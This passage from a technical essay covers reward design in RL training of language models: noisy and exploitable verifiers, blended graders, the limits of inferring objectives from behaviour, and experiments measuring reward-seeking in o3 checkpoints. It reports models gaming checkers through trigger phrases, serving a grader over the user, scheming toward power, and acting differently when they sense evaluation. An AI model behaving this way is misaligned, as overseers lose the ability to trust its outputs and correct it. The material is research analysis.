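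The results on tool calling were mixed. With three rewards, whitening scored higher than GDPO on the weighted training reward in all seven runs (1.130 against 1.089 on average), but its accuracy on new prompts was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446, a difference that could be chance. With four rewards, it again scored higher on training reward but was about 0.03 worse on new prompts. With two, it scored lower on both. The method also normalizes across the batch instead of within each group, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of whitening. GDPO itself was ahead of GRPO on new prompts with three rewards, but not with two or four.

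Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards. None of these methods recovers the true weights, because "equal weight" can mean equal weight per point, per unit of spread or per uncorrelated component. A designer has to decide which of these is meant before choosing how to normalize.

### An unreliable checker as a hidden choice of grader

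Suppose a checker accepts a correct answer with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. If the two kinds of error are independent, the checker works like a random draw from four graders. One is always right, with probability TPR·(1 − FPR). One is always wrong, with probability (1 − TPR)·FPR. The other two accept everything or reject everything, so they don't affect which answer is best. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves TPR − FPR, and the blended reward is

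r̄(y) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · c(y)

where c(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If TPR is greater than FPR, the multiplier of c(y) is positive and the best policy doesn't change, as with the earlier checker that made both kinds of error equally often. If TPR is lower, the multiplier is negative and the best policy is to be wrong. If the two are equal, every policy earns the same.

Rad and colleagues show that GRPO's normalization doesn't alter this. In the simplest version of their model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at a rate of

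−η · (TPR − FPR)/σ · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. Only the difference between the two rates can change the direction. The last factor makes progress slow when p is close to 0 or 1, and a model that never finds a correct answer learns nothing.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with a checker that made random errors at chosen rates. The table shows the share of validation problems the model solved on its first attempt after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8%.

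| TPR | FPR | Difference | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction at zero, and a difference of only −0.1 wiped out nearly all of the model's ability. The experiment gives weaker support to the other prediction, that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues don't claim to know where those runs would have finished.

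With a KL penalty, noise also affects the final policy. By the exponential formula, the best policy's odds of a correct answer are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((TPR − FPR)/κ). If the reference policy is right half the time and κ = 0.2, the best policy is right 99% of the time with a perfect checker but only 82% of the time when TPR − FPR is 0.3, because the noise shrinks the reward while the penalty stays the same size. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in experiments random errors mostly slow learning, but they lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

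How errors are grouped also matters, for the same reason as with hidden graders. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* points out that flipping every result in a group exactly reverses the advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its noise-free value. Flipping the results of individual answers gives the same average reward but scrambles the ranking within the group. With 10% of results flipped, Qwen3 8B ended with a validation score of 0.883 when whole groups were flipped, 0.863 for single answers, and 0.852 for individual tests, compared with 0.884 without noise. Some of these figures average only two runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

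Flipping every reward in up to 20% of groups lowers scores by less than one point on average, but other models are more fragile. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a math benchmark with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. With 30% flipped, TPR − FPR is still 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

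### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula for the blended reward assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. If the checker also accepts every answer containing a certain word, a wrong answer with that word earns a blended reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. Which of the two the model learns then depends on the course of training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) built such errors into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as usual. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned full reward by about step 50, and progress stalled.

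Accuracy depended on the trigger word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model solved 85.6% of problems with a clean checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" triggered acceptance, and 0.6% when "python" did. With "Certainly", the model mostly put the word before its ordinary working. With "python", it wrote code that nobody ran and made up the output instead of doing the step-by-step arithmetic it needed.

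The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A checker can have a very low false-positive rate at first because the model rarely produces the trigger, and the rate then climbs as the model learns to produce it. Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the true answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more mistakes. This is probably because a model unsure of the exact answer does best by aiming at the truth when errors on both sides are accepted, but by aiming to the accepted side of it when only one is.

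Gupta and Joshi conclude that the main question is whether the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This would explain why the leaky test suites in Zhang's experiments did little harm. Language-model judges are easier to exploit. In one study Gupta and Joshi cover, a judge tended to accept generic openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

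Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the tie directly. They had Qwen2-0.5B replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and a checker looked only at the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker would accept, and 40% wrong answers that it would reject. GRPO then raised the acceptance rate on test prompts to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

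The trainers could not have learned from the rewards that some accepted answers were wrong, because the rewards would have been the same if every accepted answer had been right. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can distinguish these two cases using the prompts, responses and rewards unless it also has other information about correctness. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers in effect added a grader that could distinguish the two cases, and using the results to correct the updates brought accuracy to 95.2%.

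### Graders used one after another

A designer may also use one grader for the first part of training and another for the rest. The weights then depend on how quickly old rewards lose their influence. The simplest case is an agent that keeps a running estimate Q of each answer's reward and moves it 1% of the way toward every new score:

Q ← Q + 0.01·(r − Q)

A score from k updates ago has weight 0.01 · 0.99ᵏ, which halves about every 69 updates. If 1,000 scores come from the tests and the next 69 from the reader, the two sources have about equal weight, even though 94% of the scores came from the tests. Suppose the agent updates its estimates for all three answers each time and picks the answer with the highest estimate. It switches from A to C after 36 updates with the reader, and from C to B after 120.

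The whitening method keeps a running estimate of this kind, averaging the correlation between rewards with a step size of 0.01. In the math experiment, the estimate started near 0.98 and needed at least 58 steps to fall below the limit of 0.55, unless new batches showed a negative correlation. By step 50, the format reward had dropped to 0.28. The method kept penalizing the format because of a correlation that no longer existed.

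A policy network stores parameters that determine probabilities, rather than an estimate for each answer, and each update builds on the last. In the idealized update that Rad and colleagues describe, each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(η·r(y)) and rescales. After many steps, the exponent contains the sum of all past rewards, so old rewards don't fade. After 1,000 updates with the tests, it would take 429 updates with the reader for C to overtake A, and 2,333 for B to overtake C. A KL penalty can make old rewards fade again. If every step also moves the log-probabilities 1% of the way toward the penalized optimum for the current grader, the policy is a geometric mixture whose weights halve every 69 updates.

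Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't follow either rule. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a softmax policy, which turns a number for each answer, called a logit, into a probability. When each answer has its own separate parameter, its logit changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where V is the policy's current average reward. The influence of a score therefore depends on how often the policy gives that answer at the time. If the tests have driven B's probability close to zero, the reader's high score for B has almost no effect, and a small group of sampled answers will rarely contain B at all. If the probability is exactly zero, no reward can bring B back.

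The order of the graders can therefore change the result. After long training on the tests in this model, the assistant gives C about three times as often as B, because the tests score C higher. When the reader takes over, the probability of C grows faster than that of B, even though she prefers B. C becomes the most common answer before B eventually overtakes it. Shang and colleagues prove that an answer with a middling reward can delay training in this way for arbitrarily long. An assistant that gives the compromise answer may therefore be partway from one grader's favorite to the other's. In a real network, answers and prompts also share parameters, so an update for one request changes the behavior on others. As a result, no fixed set of weights on past graders describes the outcome.

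## What behavior can reveal about the objective behind it

The analysis so far derived a policy from reward functions and weights. An observer of a finished assistant has to infer the objective from the policy instead. If the assistant always gives answer C, the compromise between the tests and the reader, we can describe it as maximizing a blend of their scores. But we learn little from this description about how the assistant chooses, because some blend fits any policy that doesn't waste reward.

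### Some blend fits every policy that wastes nothing

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy earns more under one reward function without earning less under another. Grand-Clément proves that when the transitions are the same under every reward function, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards in which all the weights are positive. Conversely, any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto-optimal, because a gain under one reward function without a loss under the others would raise the sum.

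A plot makes the theorem plausible. Each policy is a point, with its return under the tests on the horizontal axis and its return under the reader on the vertical axis. Answer A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.7, 0.7). Policies that choose among the answers at random fill the triangle between these points. In longer tasks with more reward functions, the achievable returns fill a polytope, and each corner comes from a policy that takes one fixed action in each state.

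If a point x is Pareto-optimal, no achievable point is better on both axes, so some straight line through x separates the achievable points from the points that are better than x on both axes. The slope of this line gives the weights. At C, the line can lie along side AC, which gives a weight of 0.7 on the tests, along side CB, which gives 0.3, or at any slope in between.

This argument alone allows a horizontal or vertical line, which would give one grader no weight. If the achievable returns filled a disc, the topmost point would be Pareto-optimal, but only a horizontal line touches the disc there. A polytope has flat sides, which leave room to tilt the line. Grand-Clément shows this algebraically. Among the achievable points that are at least as good as x under every reward function, x has the highest total return, since it is the only such point. Linear-programming duality replaces each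 "at least as good as x" requirement with an extra weight λᵢ that is zero or more. So x maximizes

Σ (1 + λᵢ)·xᵢ

over all achievable points. Each weight is at least 1, and dividing the weights by their sum turns them into odds.

The theorem depends on the agent being able to randomize. The version of C that scores only 0.45 with each grader doesn't maximize any weighted blend of their scores, but it also isn't Pareto-optimal, because an even mixture of A and B beats it with both graders. If the assistant had to give the same answer every time, C would be a reasonable compromise even though no choice of weights would make it the best answer.

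An older result of this kind is a theorem from welfare economics that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Skalse and Abate summarize in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). Each member of a group has a utility function over outcomes, and so does the group as a whole. Suppose that whenever every member gets the same expected utility from two lotteries, the group does too. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group ranks all lotteries, whereas Grand-Clément's needs only one policy, which is much weaker evidence of an objective.

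An assistant that calculates an average score for each answer always gives C, and so does one that refuses to give any answer that either grader would score below 0.6. The theorem applies to both because it concerns a policy's returns, not how the policy was produced. It also applies to an assistant that optimizes only for the worst case. That assistant maximizes the blend at the least favorable odds, though other policies may do equally well at those odds.

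The description excludes some behavior, such as giving A and B equally often. An assistant that does this earns 0.5 from each grader, less than it would earn by giving C, so no weights make this behavior optimal. By contrast, the claim that an assistant maximizes some reward function excludes no policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate note that any such policy is optimal if the reward is 0 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for every other action.

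### How narrowly choices fix the weights

An assistant that always gives C is consistent with any probability of T from 0.3 to 0.7. Watching it give C a thousand more times in response to the same request doesn't narrow that range, because every probability within it leads to the same answer.

Other requests can narrow the range. Suppose a request has only two possible answers, one that earns 1 from the tests and nothing from the reader, and one that earns 1 from the reader and nothing from the tests. If the assistant picks the first, its weight on the tests is at least 0.5. In a second request, one answer earns 0.4 from the tests alone and the other earns 0.6 from the reader alone. These tie when the weight on the tests is 0.6, so if the assistant picks the reader's answer, that weight is between 0.5 and 0.6. An observer who can always find a request that splits the remaining range in half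 can shrink the original range of 0.4 to less than 0.0004 in ten choices.

Varied choices can also refute the description. Suppose the assistant takes 0.4 from the reader over 0.6 from the tests. This implies a weight of at most 0.4 on the tests, which contradicts its first choice. Over the two requests it earns 1 from the tests and 0.4 from the reader. It could earn 1.1 and 0.5 by taking the 0.6 from the tests and giving the reader's answer to the first request half the time. Inconsistent weights always waste reward in this way. But this argument holds only if the assistant should use the same weights for every request, and it shouldn't if the requests contain clues about who is grading.

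An assistant that randomizes can reveal more than one that always gives its favorite answer. Take the policy that results from a KL penalty of strength κ and an even reference policy. If the observer knows the graders' scores, the exponential formula gives

κ · ln[π(A)/π(B)] = 2w − 1

κ · ln[π(C)/π(B)] = w − 0.3

where w is the weight on the tests. In the earlier example, the assistant gave A and B 21% of the time each and C 58% of the time. The first equation gives w = 0.5, and the second then gives κ of about 0.2. Three probabilities are enough to find both numbers, whereas "always C" left a range of 0.4 for the weight alone.

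Estimating probabilities takes many observations, however. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) considers an observer who sees noisy choices between pairs of episodes and knows each episode's reward under each of d reward functions. It sets a standard of about d·log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons for estimating the direction of the weights on those functions to within an angle ε, with probability 1 − δ. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

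Even exact weights have more than one interpretation, because rescaling a grader's scores has the same effect as changing that grader's odds. In an assistant's objective, a weight of 0.75 on the reader may mean that she is expected to grade three answers in four, or that the graders are treated as equally likely and her scores count three times as much.

### Many reward functions fit the same behavior

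An observer often doesn't know the graders' scores either. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied it in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two aims, which were to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave successfully in a particular domain.

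Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's main theorem. Let R list the reward of each state, let P_π contain the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and let P_a contain those under action a. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a) · (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0, for every action a

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹·R is the return from each state if the agent follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires that following the policy be at least as good as taking action a once and then following it. Each condition is linear in R. If the rewards also have upper and lower limits, the reward functions that satisfy these conditions form a polytope. It contains every constant reward function within the limits, and all policies are equally good under a constant reward. In the one-step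 example, if an assistant always gives C, we can infer only that C's reward is at least as high as A's and B's.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This rule selects one candidate, but a large margin is not evidence that the agent has that reward function.

Some candidate reward functions differ in ways that can never affect behavior in the environment. The best-known case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the only state with a nonzero Φ is "has written a draft", where Φ is 1. The agent gets an extra 0.9 for writing a draft and loses 1 when it leaves that state. If it leaves one step later, the loss is discounted to 0.9, so the two cancel.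 In general, shaping changes the return from a given starting state by the same amount whatever the agent does, so an observer can't tell whether the agent gets any reward for drafts as such.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains unknown about the reward function given unlimited data of many different kinds. The table gives four of its results.

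| What the observer knows | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| The total reward of every possible episode | Shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states, and rewards for steps that can't occur |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible episodes | The same, plus a constant added to every episode's total |
| A policy whose mistakes follow a known formula | Any shaping, and redistribution among next states |
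| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Redistribution means moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. Say an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either state gives the same average as 101 for X and −99 for Y, so both reward functions fit the same behavior. If the agent then moves to an environment where the action always leads to X, the first gives 1 and the second gives 101. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from behavior in the original environment can assign any average reward to actions whose transitions have changed. The ambiguity is mostly harmless if we only need a good policy for the original environment. Their result requires the reward to depend on the next state, which it doesn't in the coding example.

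More recent papers confirm that more data would not solve the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that when an agent randomizes because of an entropy bonus, its policy determines the reward for each state and action only up to shaping. It credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in econometrics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this ambiguity arises because the choice probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between the values of its actions. Researchers can add a condition that leaves just one reward function, but they choose that condition by convention and do not learn it from the agent's behavior.

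The same ambiguity affects attempts to reconstruct what a language model's training rewarded. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce it by focusing on pairs of answers that the reconstructed reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, since these pairs rule out more candidate reward functions than easy pairs do.

Even an observer who learned the assistant's exact rewards couldn't tell a blend of two graders from a single grader who gives the average of their scores.

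### Separating goals from ability and beliefs

Every method above assumes that the agent chooses well or that its mistakes follow a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Any reward function then fits any behavior, because some planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

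Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But several absurd explanations are barely longer than that. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always produces the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that looks only at the immediate reward. Reversing the signs in any explanation also takes hardly any extra code, and it gives an agent that wants the opposite and reliably picks its worst option.

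Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is longer because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. This is a conjecture, which they support by noting that people disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about which choices are rational. The argument also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make the sensible account the shortest. Still, it shows that simplicity alone is a poor guide, and they conclude that we need assumptions about goals or planning that don't come from observation.

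The coding assistant may instead always give C because its only objective is to pass the tests and it can't write code as good as A. We could ask it directly for code that passes every test. If it succeeds, inability is no longer a good explanation. If it fails, we can attribute the failure to inability only by assuming that it used its full ability.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes getting the missing assumptions by collecting behavior on tasks where the reward is known and training a model to predict the reward from the behavior. The method works to the extent that the relationship between behavior and reward is the same on new tasks.

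Beliefs cause a similar problem even when the goal is known and the agent is competent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In its training data, the first treatment has a good outcome 40% of the time and the second 60%, so it prefers the second. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. The paper constructs two models of the disease that fit the training data equally well. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer can't predict the AI's choice without knowing which model it has learned.

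The data limit the difference in success rates that the AI might expect, second treatment minus first, to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues also derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a choice in a new situation. Ruling out a choice is easier if that situation was already common in training.

### What more environments and more experts add

Many of these ambiguities shrink if the observer can watch the same agent in several environments. Each environment adds linear conditions on the reward function, and the observer can rule out any reward function that violates one of them. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any transitions needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward function up to scale and an added constant, neither of which affects behavior in their setting. The one exception is an agent with a constant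 reward, which may act in any way and so can appear to have any goal. If the observer has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

Observing agents that share a reward function but differ in patience can also help identify that function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behavior under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to recover the reward function up to a constant when the agents randomize because of an entropy bonus. The example with drafts shows why. The extra rewards of 0.9 and −1 cancel for an agent with γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.5 values the later loss at 0.5, so it comes out 0.4 ahead and writes drafts more often.

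A second environment helps only if it exposes a difference that the first one hid. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this fails when some change to the reward function amounts to shaping in both environments, perhaps with a different Φ in each. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that several experts reveal the reward function only if a matrix satisfies a rank condition. It also gives conditions under which the experts' behavior is enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward function remains ambiguous.

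Inferring a reward function from behavior is harder in strategic settings. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing one fixed pair of policies is sometimes not enough to identify the exact reward function. It therefore aims only for a reward function that leads to approximately the same strategic behavior, and finds that even this is impossible in some games.

None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's point that observing the agent in more environments need not help when the planner is unknown. The results also assume that the agent pursues the same objective wherever it is observed. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes an evaluation. Such a model may recognize an unusual environment designed to separate two reward functions as an evaluation.

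### Aims that no single reward function expresses

A weighted sum of reward functions can produce the same behavior as an agent's objective without being that objective. Skalse and Abate treat objectives as rankings of all policies, not just choices of the best one, because training rarely reaches the best policy and so the ranking of the others matters. They consider objectives that depend only on a policy's returns under several reward functions, and prove that if a single Markov reward function (one that depends only on the current state and action) ranks all policies the same way as such an objective, then some weighted sum of the original reward functions does too.

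The worst-case aim fails this test. In the two-answer example, the lowest return is 0 for always giving A or always giving B, but 1/3 for giving A one time in three. Under any single reward function, giving A with probability p has a return of

p·r(A) + (1 − p)·r(B)

which is a straight line in p and can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. Skalse and Abate show that the worst-case ranking matches a single reward function only if one of the original reward functions gives the lowest return under every policy, in which case the others never matter.

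The obstacle here is the bend in the worst-case ranking at p = 1/3. One suggested intuition is that a worst-case agent may need to remember how much of each reward it has collected. That can't explain this case, because Grand-Clément shows that with shared transitions, policies without memory can achieve every combination of expected returns.

Finite weights also can't express a strict priority, such as putting the tests first and using the reader only to break ties, because they always allow some loss on the tests in exchange for a gain with the reader. For example, weights of 1,000 on the tests and 1 on the reader may select the right policy, but they still make losing 0.0005 on the tests better than losing a full point with the reader.

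Skalse and Abate find a similar limit for risk aversion. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same way, the total reward under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total under the other. So no Markov reward function can have a total equal to, say, the logarithm of another's total across all these sequences. This is sometimes possible in an environment where many sequences can't occur, but the same reward function might not work in a different environment. The same is true of an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does.

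Because of these limits, an observer can learn about an agent's objective from more than its preferred policy. When answers A, B and C are all available, an assistant that puts a weight of 0.6 on the tests always gives C, and so does one that maximizes the worst case. If C becomes unavailable, the first assistant always gives A, while the second gives A and B equally often.

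## Rival explanations of blended behavior and the tests that separate them

Suppose an observer finds that equal weights on the two graders fit everything the coding assistant does, including giving answer C when nothing in the request hints at which grader is in use. The observer still doesn't know the assistant's motives, because several quite different ones lead to C.

The assistant may value passing tests and writing readable code roughly equally, each for its own sake, and pick C because it offers the best combination of the two. Or it may be a reward-seeker that wants a high score from whoever is grading, doesn't know who that is, and picks C because C scores best on average. It may have several narrower motivations that different contexts switch on, such as a drive to pass tests when it sees a test folder and a drive to explain when the user sounds like a beginner. Or it may follow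 a single proxy, such as "write the kind of code found in a good textbook", which scores 0.7 with both graders although the assistant cares about neither tests nor readers.

All four receive the same rewards in training as long as they produce the same answers. To tell them apart, an observer has to change something that makes their answers differ.

### What each explanation predicts

| Change | Values the blend | Reward-seeker | Patchwork | Single proxy |
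|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant learns that T is grading | C | A | A if the news resembles a trained trigger, otherwise C | C |
| Assistant learns that T grades 60% of answers | C | C | Probably C | C |
| Assistant learns that T grades 90% of answers | C | A | Probably C | C |
| Request has a test folder, but assistant knows R is grading | C | B | A | C |
| Assistant learns that a new grader scores only brevity | C | Shortest answer | Probably C | C |
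| Textbook-style answer scores 0.3 with both graders, an odd-looking one 0.8 | Odd-looking | Odd-looking | Depends on the triggers | Textbook-style |

The 60% row shows how easily a test can fail. C is the best choice for a reward-seeker whenever it puts the probability of T between 30% and 70%, so it has no reason to switch within that range. An experimenter who moved the agent's belief from 50% to 60% and saw no change could not tell whether the agent was a reward-seeker.

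The test folder distinguishes a patchwork from a reward-seeker because it is a familiar cue that conflicts with what the assistant knows. A reward-seeker treats the folder as evidence about the grader, so it ignores the folder once it has better evidence. In a patchwork, the folder switches on a motivation regardless of who is grading.

Only the last row separates valuing the blend from following a proxy. The two graders agree there, so the weights don't matter, and an assistant that picks the textbook-style answer loses reward under any blend. New conflicts between T and R can't distinguish an assistant with even weights from a reward-seeker with even odds, because both will resolve every conflict the same way.

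Another test is to offer the assistant a chance to find out who is grading in exchange for some of its score. A reward-seeker should accept, while an assistant that values the blend should decline, since the answer wouldn't change what it does.

The test in the first row can mislead in both directions. An assistant that wants to help the user might hear that tests will grade the code, conclude that the user mainly needs code that passes them, and switch to A. A reward-seeker might suspect that the announcement is a test of its loyalty to users, and keep giving C because it expects the real grader to reward that.

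Telling the assistant that nobody is grading doesn't help much either. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that a reward-seeker's behavior without a reward is ambiguous. The reward-seeker might well act as though it could still be in training, and would then keep giving C.

### Why training might produce a patchwork

The patchwork explanation comes from the behavioral selection model, which predicts a model's motivations from the behavior that training reinforces. It starts with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose a coding model's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model. The coding model's actions affect both quantities, which determine the reward. The reward determines how much influence the motivation behind those actions will have in the deployed model, and that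 influence affects what the deployed model does. Training favors a motivation if the actions it leads to increase its influence through this chain.

Redwood Research uses the graph to identify three families of motivation that gain about as much influence as possible. Fitness-seekers aim at influence in the deployed model or at something just before it on the graph, such as reward. Schemers aim at something after it, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means to that end. Kludges (the patchworks in the table) aim at several things further back on the graph that together produce a high reward.

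In the coding example, a drive to pass correct tests is not enough to earn the highest reward, because some test cases may be wrong and the reward model also scores other qualities. A patchwork that earned the maximum would also need a drive to pass the wrong tests and a drive to score well with the reward model, all in the right proportions. If all these drives were always active with fixed weights, the patchwork would be identical to valuing the blend. The two differ because a drive in a patchwork can be active in some contexts and absent in others, and it then has to earn reward only where it is active.

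Developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward function. A patchwork of drives, one for each kind, could then earn nearly all the available reward, and following a fixed habit is faster than working out who is grading. The main argument against a patchwork is that it includes no drive for an unfamiliar task. If the model can already tell what would score well on that task, a motivation that uses this knowledge will earn more reward, and training will strengthen that motivation. Redwood Research adds that training may have more occasions to reinforce a goal that applies everywhere than one that applies in a few places.

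A small calculation shows how the two sides can balance. Let p be the share of responses in which the model reasons about its grader, and let g be the extra reward that such responses earn on average. In the simplest policy-gradient model, the log-odds of p grow at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p) · g

At p = 1%, growth is about 25 times slower than at p = 50%. Meanwhile, task-specific habits improve, which shrinks g, and if g reaches zero early, reasoning about the grader stays rare. But with a hundred kinds of task, reasoning about the grader may benefit from training on all of them, while a habit that suits one kind benefits only from training on that kind. More varied training should therefore favor reward-seeking over a patchwork of habits, if reasoning about graders carries over between tasks better than the habits do.

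The main objections to the selection model concern what it leaves out. Real training stops far short of the highest possible reward, so much of a model's behavior still comes from imitating text, and a model can finish training without ever trying an exploit that would increase its reward. The order of events can matter too, since a model that loses reward for a crude exploit early on may never try a subtler one that would have worked. Developers also train models on written descriptions of the character they want, which shapes motivations more directly than rewards do, and a capable model might reflect on its own aims and revise them. Supporters can accept most of this and treat selection as one influence among several, much as evidence shifts a prior belief without replacing it. The objections make it harder to predict which motivation a model will have, but they don't affect the table's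 predictions about how each motivation would appear in behavior.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports the most direct experiment so far. It measures how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

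Their examples show why they didn't simply tell the model. In one, which they also describe in their shorter *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved near the end of training), reasoned about the grader and returned 4. But when GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between a grader and users, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. A model that sides with the user in such a case may be following the user regardless of reward, or it may have guessed what the real grader rewards.

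Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs through further training. For each fictional world, they generated about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos, that describe the world as though it were real. In one world, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents are split evenly between the two parties and describe only what each prefers. They never show a model acting on those preferences, because the model being trained might then just imitate what it read.

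They then trained a second copy of the model on the reverse, with the grader preferring loops and users preferring comprehensions. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% is only a few points from its limit. A 9-point rise from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while the same rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4.

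The documents include an opposing party because, when they described only one party's wishes, the models assumed everyone else shared them. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favored comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions. When the two parties openly disagree, a model can't explain siding with the grader as a way to serve the other party.

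### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run without safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should influence few models, a fictional EU regulation. Each combination of style, pair of parties and direction needed its own copy, for a total of 36 per checkpoint.

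Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Højmark and colleagues estimate the probability of a real increase at above 99.9% in each case. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of coding tasks with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely fell than rose.

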